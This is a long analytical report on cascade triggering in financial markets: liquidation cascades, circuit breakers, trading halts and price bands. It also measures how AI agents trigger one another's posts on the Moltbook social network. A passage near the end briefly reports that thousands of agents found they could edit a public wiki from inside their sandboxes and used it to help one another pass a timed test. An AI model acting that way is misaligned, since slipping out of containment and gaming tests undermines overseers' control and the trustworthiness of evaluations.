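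The ratio of buying to selling did become less variable before all six crashes with data. Garcia Seuma compared this with 300 ordinary moments, and chance is very unlikely to explain all six together. The pattern would still make a poor alarm. Before four of the six crashes, the variability was below the 5th percentile of the ordinary moments. An alarm set at that level and checked once a day between May 2022 and October 2025 would have caught those four crashes and gone off falsely about sixty times.

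### A large shock at a low n

A common shock can force selling on this scale with little triggering. If the price falls 11% for any reason, the exchange closes every long position just opened with tenfold leverage. With n at 0.2, eliminating all triggering between Hyperliquid's forced sales would have reduced them by a fifth. Lower leverage would have prevented more of them, because an 11% fall would have closed fewer positions. AI agents with similar limits on losses could respond to one piece of news in the same way, and measuring an n well below 1 in earlier tests would not reveal that risk.

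A loss of liquidity deepened the fall. On the seven exchanges Amberdata measured, buy orders within 0.5% of Bitcoin's price averaged 65% below their starting level during the forty minutes. The research firm Kaiko attributes this to market makers pulling back and reports that several order books looked empty for minutes. But liquidity was lowest at 21:27, after prices had reached their low, so completely empty books cannot explain most of the decline.

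Liquidity had only partly recovered three weeks later. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, followed five contracts on Hyperliquid. At three weeks, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was within 1.2 times its old level on all five, which on its own would have suggested that the market had recovered. But on four of them, the amount on offer at those prices was still 21% to 34% lower. With the same number of vulnerable positions, that reduction alone would raise n by between a quarter and a half.

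The low estimate of n comes from one author's analysis of one event, measured against the price of Bitcoin. It may have been higher for smaller coins, which had thinner order books and fell much further. Uniswap's token fell by as much as 70%, compared with 15% for Bitcoin.

Triggering between exchanges is the largest gap. Hyperliquid liquidates positions according to a mark price, which is the median of three numbers: one from its own order book, one from the prices of perpetual futures on Binance and four other exchanges, and one mainly from an index of outside prices. A fall on Hyperliquid alone therefore moves the mark price little, while a fall on the other exchanges can set off liquidations on Hyperliquid within seconds. The main loop probably runs through all the exchanges, with forced sales on one lowering its price, arbitrage traders spreading the fall to the rest, and liquidations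 there pushing prices down further.

Weak links between exchanges add up, as do those between kinds of agents. If a dollar of forced sales on one of ten equally large exchanges triggers 12 cents of sales there and 8 cents on each of the other nine, n is 0.12 within any single exchange but 0.12 + 9 × 0.08 = 0.84 for the whole market, which multiplies a shock by about six. Garcia Seuma's estimate may already include part of this effect, because liquidations on other exchanges happened at the same moments and could have inflated k. Separating the effects within and between exchanges would require detailed records of forced sales from all the large exchanges, and Binance no longer publishes its own in enough detail.

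## Trading halts and price limits: which ones dampened cascades

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no market-wide pause to interrupt the crash of 10 October 2025. US stock and futures exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause or limit trading once prices cross a threshold, after the crash of October 1987. Rules that hold a price for a few seconds while buyers return have shown the most promising results. Fifteen-minute halts of the whole market seem mainly to have postponed selling, and thresholds set close together probably increased it. The studies measured volatility, trading costs and price reversals, not n before and after a halt, so any effect on triggering is inferred.

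### What a circuit breaker can change

A rule can affect the outside events that start cascades, the number of further events each event triggers, or only the timing of those events.

| What changes | Example | Effect on n |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events | The exchange rejects orders that are clearly mistakes | None, but fewer cascades start |
| Number of triggered events | The exchange cancels orders during a pause, or refuses stop orders | Lower |
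| Timing of triggered events | The exchange halts trading and keeps every order for the reopening | None |

Hyperliquid's backstop fund reduced the number of triggered events by keeping forced sales off the order book. Refusing stop orders should do the same, but traders can get round the rule. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped accepting them after a turbulent morning in August 2015, according to its own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Its sister exchange NYSE Arca already refused them, but in the first half hour that morning it executed 7.7 times its usual volume of market orders, which accept any available price. Many had probably begun as stop orders that brokers held themselves and converted when the price fell far enough.

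Delaying orders without cancelling any leaves n unchanged. If each reaction comes d seconds later, the kernel φ(u) becomes φ(u − d), which shifts the curve without changing the area under it, and that area is n. With n = 1.2, each round of triggering still has 1.2 times as many events as the last, so the rounds double in size after about four. If a round takes one second, adding a five-second delay stretches those four rounds from 4 seconds to 24. The extra time helps if someone uses it to intervene or if some traders change their minds.

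Real halts often delete some traders' reactions and delay others'. During the halts of March 2020, the exchange operator Cboe accepted new orders on most of its markets and queued them for the reopening. It kept or cancelled orders that were already waiting depending on a setting for each trader's connection. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* describes the same arrangement for pauses in single stocks.

A halt can also change D, the buy orders waiting at each price. This changes the ratio n = S/D, where S is the selling that each one-tick fall triggers. If S stays the same, n falls by half when the halt doubles D, and it doubles when the halt scares away half of the buyers.

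### How much a five-second pause removes

If a pause permanently cancels every reaction due while it lasts, the amount of triggering it removes depends on the kernel.

With an exponential kernel whose influence halves every five seconds, a five-second pause removes half of an event's remaining triggering, no matter when the pause starts. At n = 0.9, an event just before the pause leads to 4.5 further events on average, counting all later rounds, instead of the nine it would have led to without the pause.

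The power-law kernel that Hardiman and colleagues found in E-mini futures, with an exponent of 1.15, has a much longer tail. Ignoring its steeper decline after about 1,000 seconds, the share of triggering that a pause from time a to time b removes, out of all that remains at time a, is

1 − (a/b)^0.15.

A pause from second 1 to second 6 removes 1 − (1/6)^0.15, or about 24%. For older events, the same pause removes far less:

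| Time from the event to the start of the pause | Removed, exponential kernel | Removed, power-law kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50% | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 1% |

Including the steeper decline raises the 24% to about 31%. Without it, a pause that starts after one second has to last about 100 seconds to remove half of the remaining triggering, and a fifteen-minute pause removes 64% of it.

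Filimonov and Sornette attributed the kernel's long tail to changes in outside activity. If they are right, less of the triggering comes late, and a short pause removes more of it. But a trader can resend a cancelled order once the market reopens, so both columns probably overstate the effect of a pause.

After trading reopens, each event triggers as many others on average as it did before the pause, unless the pause also changed the number of waiting buyers. If that average, n, is 1.2, a pause that removes half of the pending reactions makes the cascade more likely to die out, but a cascade that survives starts growing again.

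### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

US exchanges halt trading in all shares and stock options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They do so again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day and only before 15:25. As the COVID-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the first threshold on four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the details:

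| Date | Halt began (New York) | Day's low, after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second threshold. The halts may still have made the declines smaller than they would otherwise have been.

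The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from six trading and investment firms, so it was largely judging its own rules. It noted that quotes steadied soon after each reopening and that every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. For the three morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions combined were about as large as an ordinary opening auction in January.

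Steadier quotes are weak evidence that the halts worked, because the first minutes of a session are usually the most volatile. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and volatility would probably have subsided during the morning anyway. There is also no comparison group of US stocks that kept trading during the halts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change after an intervention with the change in a comparison group. Just after trading reopened, volatility and the gap between bid and ask prices increased. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. These purchases are the best sign that the halts did more than postpone sales, because more buying lowers S/D. A separate study by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found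 that selling pressure eased and returns stabilised after the halts.

In the futures market, an overnight price limit stopped the E-mini from trading more than 5% below its previous close. The E-mini reached this limit in the nights before the first three halts, but the limit did not prevent the fall on any of the three mornings. On 16 March the index was down 7% one second after the stock market opened. The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7%.

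Market history also suggests that limits can spread losses over several days. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest cumulative losses. This is weak evidence that circuit breakers caused the losses, since countries with fragile markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

### The magnet effect

A halt can affect trading before it happens, which is called the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt soon have a reason to sell while they still can, and their sales move the price closer to the threshold. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) used an early model to show that traders who bring their orders forward can make prices more variable.

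Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model of a whole market and compared its behaviour with and without a circuit breaker. As Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains, the effect arises in four steps:

1. During a halt, investors cannot adjust their holdings, whatever news arrives.
2. As a halt becomes more likely, they want to hold fewer shares when it begins.
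3. The price has to fall far enough to attract other investors who will take those shares.
4. The lower price makes a halt more likely still, which gives the remaining holders a stronger reason to sell.

The average number of further events each event triggers, n, rises as the market approaches the threshold, so a halt or price limit can worsen a cascade even if the price never reaches that threshold.

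Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume increased, and the distribution of price changes tilted further towards large falls. These results fit the model, but deep falls tend to be volatile even in markets without circuit breakers. Close approaches were also rare. The MWCB Working Group counted only five days between 2013 and its 2021 report when the index fell by 6% or more, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

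No market-wide halt occurred on 24 August 2015, but market makers told the NYSE that they bought less that morning partly because they feared one. A halt could have forced them to hold positions for longer than they expected.

Evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that traders did not rush to trade as a halt approached. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that they held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. On 18 March, the only day when the market took hours to approach the threshold, the number of shares on offer at the best prices in the last few minutes was close to January levels for most groups of securities. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and then rose again without reaching the 7% threshold.

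The working group also argued that the index had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds, since it fell well past 7% but stopped short of 13%. This is a poor test of the magnet effect, which speeds up a fall towards a threshold but does not imply that the price will stop there.

The strongest cases for a magnet effect come from rules with two thresholds close together. On 27 October 1997, the US market closed for 30 minutes after falling 4.5%. It reopened at 15:06, and 24 minutes later it had fallen about 7% in total and reached the second threshold, which closed it for the day. The working group reported a consensus afterwards that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling.

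China adopted nearly the same thresholds in January 2016, with a first halt at 5% and a second at 7%. The circuit breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities soon abolished it. An advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later cited evidence that selling had intensified near the 7% threshold, as traders tried to finish before the breaker closed the market. Wang, Kim and colleagues also found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the breakers had failed.

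We cannot tell from these three days how far prices would have fallen without a second threshold, because both markets were already falling quickly. But they support Chen's advice to set thresholds wider where prices normally move more. Another possible remedy is to halt trading when volatility, rather than price, crosses a threshold, which reduces the side effects in the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

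### Price bands in single stocks

US exchanges also limit the price of each stock and exchange-traded fund separately. (An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of assets, such as the shares in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange.) The rule, which they introduced in 2013, works in three steps:

1. The exchanges forbid trades too far from a reference price, usually the average over the last five minutes. For securities above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds and 10% for the rest. In August 2015, both bands were twice as wide in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day.
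2. If the best bid or offer gets stuck at the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to clear the orders there.
3. If they do not, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

This rule's predecessor had no 15-second stage. It halted a stock for five minutes as soon as the price had moved 10% within five minutes, even if a mistaken trade caused the move. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that most prices at the edge of a band moved away within the 15 seconds, so trading never paused. Large securities had fewer pauses than under the earlier rule, and small ones had more. After a pause, prices tended to return inside the old band, which suggests that orders had often run out briefly and that the security's value had not changed.

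The bands had their first market-wide test on 24 August 2015, when US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after falls abroad. There were 1,278 pauses that day, mostly in the first hour, compared with 39 on a typical day. Exchange-traded funds and similar products accounted for 1,061 of them. Many securities paused again after reopening. On NYSE Arca, 79 securities paused five times or more, about seven times each on average.

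More than 60% of the pauses happened while prices were rising. The bands narrowed to half their width at 9:45, and by then the rule, which was meant to contain sudden falls, was mainly slowing the recovery. At 9:40 a fund could fall 10% without pausing, but at 9:50 it could rise only 5%. Fifty pauses occurred at 9:45 alone.

The pauses probably also caused one another. A market maker who buys a fund's shares usually hedges by selling some of the shares that the fund owns. When trading in several of those shares was paused, market makers could neither hedge nor tell what the fund was worth, and some stopped trading. This left fewer waiting orders for the funds, which made the funds more likely to hit their own price bands. Wilson and colleagues based this account largely on interviews with traders, including an unnamed one who asked for "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". ICI,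 the trade association of US investment funds, and the heads of two exchange groups blamed the day's volatility on the trading rules, not on the design of the funds.

The interviews do not show how many pauses were caused by earlier ones. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compared funds that paused with funds that did not. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same comparison gave a ratio of five for the loss of waiting orders and 21 for how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. This suggests that a common shock, with many investors selling US shares at once, contributed to the pauses, in addition to any triggering between funds.

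*Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) covers a longer period, the first four months of 2020. It reports that prices reversed after 76% of the pauses triggered by the bands in larger securities and 79% in smaller ones. These reversals fit the idea that pauses interrupt temporary shortages of orders. However, prices that have overshot are more likely to hit a band, so reversals would be common even if the pauses had no effect.

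Moise therefore also compared securities that paused with others that had reached their bands without pausing. Trading costs were higher after pauses in both size groups. In the smaller securities, prices also strayed further from the random path they would follow if they reflected news promptly. But pauses happen where the shortage of orders lasts longest, so the securities that paused were probably in worse condition to begin with.

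### Short pauses in futures

On 6 May 2010, the E-mini stopped falling when a five-second pause interrupted a shortage of buy orders. Similar pauses work less well when news is moving prices. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied E-mini halts that began immediately after economic data releases. They compared each price change with the change that other observable factors implied. Prices deviated systematically from these benchmarks, mostly by overshooting.

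One explanation is that traders treat the halt as further news, in which case it can act as a new outside event. In an earlier summary of the research, Winkelmann (2025) described the halt as adding information to the original announcement, and also noted that it delayed the move to a new price.

Selection could also explain the overshooting. The pause starts only when the price has moved far enough, and a move that overshoots is more likely to get that far, so some overshooting would appear after pauses even if they had no effect. A fairer comparison would pair announcements that just triggered a pause with ones that narrowly missed triggering one.

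A five-second trading pause may be long enough for buyers to return when buy orders have briefly run out. If the price is moving because of real news, such as an unexpected inflation figure, the pause only delays traders in finding a new price. An exchange's computer detects a rapid price change in both cases.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

An exchange can also slow trading permanently by collecting orders and matching them all at one price, for example once a second. Every order still reaches the market, but traders no longer see each small price change.

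Combining orders in a single auction can reduce triggering when some orders push the price up and others push it down. Suppose that one second of continuous trading would have produced four one-tick price changes, each equally likely to be up or down. In a single auction, they cancel out with probability 6/16, or 38%. Otherwise, traders see one change of two or four ticks, so programs that would have reacted four times have at most one change to react to.

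Auctions help less in a sell-off, because orders can't cancel out if everyone is selling. Stop orders triggered by one auction go into the next, so each auction allows one round of triggering. If each sell order triggers an average of 1.2 more (n = 1.2) and programs react every 10 milliseconds in continuous trading, rounds of selling double in size in about 40 milliseconds. Holding auctions every second lengthens that to about four seconds but doesn't change n.

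The way trading reopens after a halt may affect whether another pause follows. After the halts of March 2020, NYSE Arca and one of Cboe's exchanges postponed the reopening of a fund if its auction price would have fallen outside a set range. Nasdaq did not have this rule at the time but has since adopted it. According to the working group, funds without the rule were more likely to pause again within five or thirty minutes. This evidence is observational, and funds listed on different exchanges may differ in other ways.

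### When one venue halts and another stays open

If only one of two linked markets closes, traders can move to the other. Subrahmanyam's model predicts that when traders switch from the larger market to the smaller one, prices become more variable in the smaller market and less variable in the larger one.

Halting trading on only one exchange can make a cascade worse. Suppose a future trades on two equally deep exchanges and n is 0.9 for the whole market. If one exchange closes, half the waiting buy orders are out of reach. If every seller moves to the other exchange and no buyer does, S stays the same while D halves, so n doubles to 1.8. For n to stay at 0.9, half the selling has to wait or all the buyers from the closed exchange have to move too. Some shares kept falling after the 2010 futures pause.

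In August 2015, the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it depends on the official S&P 500 index, which understated the fall. The SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, shows that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8% and the E-mini fell 7%, while the official index fell only 5.2%. The index still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not opened there, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of its companies in the index.

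In March 2020, futures trading did not stop automatically when the stock market halted. The futures exchange's staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Over the four days of halts, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Futures now reopen five minutes before shares after such a halt, so that futures prices can guide the stock market's auctions.

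Halting single stocks creates a similar gap, because funds that own them keep trading. In early 2020, each additional pause among S&P 500 companies was associated with a 0.53 percentage point increase in Moise's measure of daily price jumps in the largest S&P 500 fund. The increase was only 0.16 points after Moise controlled for the general level of expected volatility, so most of the association arose because turbulent days had more of both pauses and jumps.

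### Which designs dampened triggering

| Design | Likely effect on triggering | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds at the edge of a price band | Dampened it when orders briefly ran out | Many cases, but no comparison with trading without bands |
| Five-second futures pause, May 2010 | Dampened it | One case; low prices alone might have attracted buyers |
| US market-wide halts, March 2020 | Mostly postponed it, perhaps dampened it slightly | Four halts in ten days; more buying of hard-hit stocks afterwards |
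| Overnight price limit in futures, March 2020 | Postponed it | Three nights, each followed by a market-wide halt |
| Short futures pauses after economic news | Postponed the price change and may have enlarged it | Systematic overshooting, part of which may be selection |
| Five-minute pauses in single securities, August 2015 | Made it worse among funds | Repeated pauses on one morning, and interviews |
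| Two thresholds close together, 1997 and 2016 | Made it worse | Three days in two falling markets |
| Auctions at fixed intervals | Slow it; dampen it only when buyers and sellers offset one another | Calculation |

There is stronger evidence that particular design details did harm than that halts help in general. Price bands that narrowed at 9:45 delayed price recovery, and exchanges can correct that without knowing n. It is much harder to establish whether the market-wide halts prevented a larger fall, and *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) still calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

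Exchanges could directly measure how the length of a pause affects triggering by running an experiment. They would vary pause lengths at random among similar stocks, record every cancelled and resubmitted order, and compare how many price changes each event triggers after trading resumes. Researchers could then use the order records to check whether longer pauses only delayed the same orders.

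## Moltbook: triggering measured on a social network of AI agents

Analysts of market data have to infer which price change triggered which. On Moltbook, a site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, replies can be counted directly because every comment records the post or comment it answers. In the site's first week, a comment drew 0.134 replies on average, so replies alone were far below the critical level of one per comment. This count omits cases where agents read comments and then wrote new posts. Nobody has measured the spectral radius, which could have been anywhere from 0.13 to about 1 depending on how often that happened.

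### What the site recorded

Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents publish posts in topic communities and comment on posts or on one another's comments, and votes influence which posts the site shows first. People may read but are not supposed to write. Agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and wakes at set intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), on each visit the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook, looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and stops until the next visit. The interval between visits was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

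Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed a public archive of the first week, 28 January to 4 February, with 119,677 posts and 223,317 comments. Counting needs no kernel and no baseline. Eziz followed each comment's link to its parent and averaged the number of direct replies at each level:

| Item | Direct replies on average |
|---|---|
| Post with at least one comment | 5.57 |
| First-level comment (on a post) | 0.153 |
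| Second-level comment (on a first-level comment) | 0.008 |
| All comments | 0.134 |

Only 9.6% of comments received any reply. The share was 9.8% among comments that the archive followed for at least an hour, so observing comments for longer would hardly have changed the result. No thread went deeper than five levels.

Because the true count is known, the archive also shows how inaccurate a fitted model can be. Eziz fitted an exponential kernel to the delays of first replies. The fit gave an average of 0.104 replies per comment, about a fifth too low, because comments that got one reply often got more. It gave a median delay of 40 seconds, while the actual median was 4.55 seconds.

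### Fast reactions, few reactions

For comparison, Eziz applied the same methods to 9,878 comments from six Reddit communities on programming, data science and AI, nearly all from the same week:

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that got a reply | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| Median delay of the first reply | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Average depth of a thread | 1.38 levels | 2.17 levels |

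Replies came about 500 times faster on Moltbook than on Reddit, but a comment was only about a quarter as likely to get one. On Reddit, 36.2% of comments drew at least one reply, so n, the average number of direct replies per comment, was at least 0.36. A Reddit comment therefore started a chain of at least 1.6 comments on average, counting itself, compared with 1.15 on Moltbook.

At each site's median reply delay, ten rounds of replies would take 45 seconds on Moltbook and six and a half hours on Reddit. A software change that made agents reply more often could therefore set off a very fast cascade on a quiet site.

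The comparison between Moltbook and Reddit is rough because the Reddit communities were technical, while 85% of Moltbook's comments were in general and social communities, which supplied nearly all the fast replies. In Moltbook's own technical communities, only 1.7% of comments got a reply, with a median delay of 104 seconds. Eziz also counts agents answering themselves as replies, so some of the fastest replies may be one agent continuing its own comment. Eziz adds that Moltbook's ranking, moderation or batch processing could produce the same pattern of few but fast replies.

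### Two thirds of events had a parent

The archive contains 342,994 posts and comments, and 65% of these events are comments with a recorded parent. If comments never lead to posts, the spectral radius is the comment-to-comment figure of 0.134. A post then triggers a few comments, which trigger hardly any more, so the network can be far from instability even though most of its activity is triggered. Treating posts and comments as one kind of event would instead give n = 0.65.

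Even the 65% depends on the assumption that the parent caused the reply. An agent that wakes on schedule and comments on whatever tops the feed would have commented on a different post if that one had been missing. Two findings suggest that many agents did this. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs it examined. And when the interval between visits fell to 30 minutes, the share of posts that got any comment dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%, as posts multiplied faster than comments. This would happen if agents could make only a limited number of comments, so that an extra post mostly diverted comments from others. But the site was also changing in other ways that fortnight, which may have contributed to the drop.

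### What reply links miss

Reply links also undercount triggering. An agent may read a thread and then write its own post, comment in another community or act outside Moltbook, and none of these actions has a parent link to that thread.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced six themes that had made headlines, among them machine consciousness and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism. On average, 91% of the material was in top-level posts and 9% in replies. Li takes this as a sign that people were broadcasting the themes through their agents. But the split could look the same if agents had picked up the themes from one another's posts, and a count of replies would miss that kind of spread.

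In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to capture reactions without reply links by checking whether another agent later commented on the same post. For three agents in a community called crab-rave, they report that this happened after 97.32% of comments (their detailed table has 100%), although none of these comments got a direct reply. They conclude that comments often trigger other agents' behaviour.

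The figure is not evidence of that, because crab-rave had 4,332 comments on 11 posts, or 394 per post, so almost every comment was followed by another, whatever the cause. The average time to the first follow-up ranged from 26 minutes to almost two and a half hours, depending on the agent. In the largest community, which had 2.25 comments per post, the rate for one very active agent was 37%.

A second result in *MoltGraph* has a similar flaw. Posts on which at least five agents commented or voted within ten minutes received about six times as much activity over five days as similar posts without such a burst. But the total includes the burst itself, and whatever attracted the first agents to a post probably attracted later ones too.

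*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents' posts hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they had interacted with. This counts against strong influence, but the study measured what agents wrote about, and n depends on how much they write. A comment could still raise n by prompting an agent to post again on its usual subject.

### How many new posts would make the system critical

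The missing link can be worked out as an unknown. Suppose that posts trigger no posts directly and that a comment leads to x new posts on average:

| | Posts triggered | Comments triggered |
|---|---|---|
| By one post | 0 | 5.57 |
| By one comment | x | 0.134 |

With replies to replies included, a post brings on 5.57/(1 − 0.134) = 6.43 comments. These lead to 6.43x new posts, so the spectral radius reaches 1 when

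x = 1/6.43 ≈ 0.16.

One new post for every six or so comments would be enough. (Using the first-level figure of 0.153 in place of the average gives 0.15.)

That threshold is too low if many new posts get no comments, because 5.57 is an average over only the posts that got at least one. All 119,677 posts in the archive average 1.87 comments each, which raises the threshold to 0.54, or 0.52 with the first-level figure.

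But the higher threshold is based on incomplete data. Eziz's archive has 38,166 posts but no comments for the 41.7 hours from the morning of 31 January, and its comment records begin less than three hours before that gap. Leaving out the posts from the gap lowers the threshold to about 0.37. In the fuller collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 90.1% of posts from the week before 5 February had a comment, compared with 29% in Eziz's archive. If the posts with comments drew 6.43 each, the threshold was about 0.17. Some of those comments may have come after the first week, but the lower end of the range looks more likely for that period.

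There is another way to express x that doesn't depend on the gap. At the threshold, each post leads through its comments to exactly one further post, so in a steady system every post would owe its existence to an earlier comment. Below it, the share of posts that comments prompted fixes the spectral radius:

| Share of posts prompted by comments | Spectral radius | Posts per outside post, counting itself |
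|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 10 |

The radius rises steeply at first as the share of posts prompted by comments grows. If comments prompted one post in ten, the radius would be nearly three times its value from reply links alone.

A share near 100% is implausible, because many posts had an obvious outside purpose. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, about 40% of all posts were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens. If comments prompted none of these, the share was at most 60% and the radius at most about 0.79, assuming the first week's reply rates. This ceiling also assumes that posts don't directly prompt other posts. If each post directly prompted 0.3 others on average, for instance because agents copied the token commands, every threshold for x would fall by 30%.

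Reply counts alone therefore do not show that Moltbook was far below critical. They show that conversations under a post died out quickly.

### People, scripts and shared instructions

It is also unclear whether these numbers describe the behaviour of programs or their owners, because Moltbook could not check which had written a post. Li tried to tell them apart by how regularly each agent posted, measured as the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), and put the rest in neither group.

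The method probably misclassifies many programs as human. Events that arrive purely at random have a ratio of 1. Events that trigger one another come in bursts, which raise the ratio, so the method would tend to classify agents that reacted to one another as human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their study, and interpreted it as a sign of scripts. One of these agents had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person.

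Li's main check relied on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. However, Li dates the restart to 3 February, while Eziz's archive has comments from early on 2 February onwards, with no gap longer than six hours. Either the dates are wrong or the site wasn't fully offline, and either would weaken the check.

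Human steering affects what n means. If a person tells an agent to post about a new subject, the post is an outside event. But if a person reads a thread and tells the agent to answer, the reply counts as triggered even though a human helped trigger it, so n measures agents and their owners together. n could change considerably if owners stopped reading threads and prompting replies.

Scripted comments can also look like triggering. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on 5 February, the day after Eziz's archive ends. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one operator ran all four accounts, which would make the operator's script the common cause of these closely timed comments.

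The checklist that agents downloaded was a shared cause of activity across the whole site. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instructions. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

The evidence on posting limits is harder to interpret. From 8 February, new agents could write at most three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0, but posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, so other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4. The comment cap alone cannot explain this drop, because agents that would otherwise have made more than 20 comments would still have made 20. The number of new agents nearly tripled at the same time, and many of them probably only posted. An earlier limit of 100 comments a day, at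 least 20 seconds apart, had no visible effect on the site's overall activity.

### Eight months of data

Conversations stayed shallow in later records too. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected up to 6 October. In a critical branching process, the depth of a thread grows with the square root of its size, so a thread with a hundred times as many comments is ten times as deep. On Moltbook, depth grew roughly as size to the power 0.1, so such a thread was only 1.6 times as deep, and the additional comments almost entirely added width.

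This is good evidence against critical reply chains in ordinary threads. But the analysis left out threads with 100 comments or more, which hold about 62% of all comments and which the site's interface does not always return in full. Like Eziz's count, it also misses cases where a comment prompts a new post, because every new post starts a new tree.

Spam distorts the later averages. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with about 10 million comments, half of all stored comments. Without this spam, there were about 2.3 comments per post, so the system would become critical at roughly 0.43 new posts per comment. The true threshold may be lower, because the collection is missing some comments on the oldest posts. The number of active agents fell from a weekly peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. This decline doesn't determine the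 value of n, because a population can also shrink when owners switch agents off.

### What a proper measurement needs

To count triggering, analysts need a log that records:

1. Everything the agent read before each decision, including the decisions to do nothing.
2. What woke it: the schedule, a notification or a person.
3. The version of its instructions and the operator behind the account.
4. All its actions, including new posts and actions on other sites, each recorded once.

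The first item, a record of what each agent saw before it acted, is the rarest. *MoltGraph* has only 31 snapshots of the feed, taken on average 10.5 hours apart, which cannot show what an agent saw before a reply that took five seconds. A better record exists for a smaller case. In June 2026 thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs what each agent could see before it wrote. Simple models in which agents copy what they can see reproduced how many met on a page and how they built their names. The reconstruction narrows the possible causes of an action to things the agent could have seen, although agents built on the same model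 might also make the same choice independently.

Random assignment can separate these explanations. In a 2013 experiment on human users, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen items a single upvote and found that further upvotes became 32% more likely. On a site like Moltbook, the operator could hide a comment from randomly chosen agents that would otherwise have read it, then compare all their later posts and comments with those of agents that saw it. The count has to cover the whole site because a comment that only changes where an agent writes has not triggered any extra activity. Multiplying the difference per reader by the number of readers gives the comment's row of the two-by-two table, including x. Hiding posts in the same way gives the other row.

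Hiding a comment from one reader at a time measures only direct triggering. To measure whole cascades, the operator would have to hide it from everyone in some communities and from no one in others. Otherwise, agents that never saw the comment could still react to agents that did.

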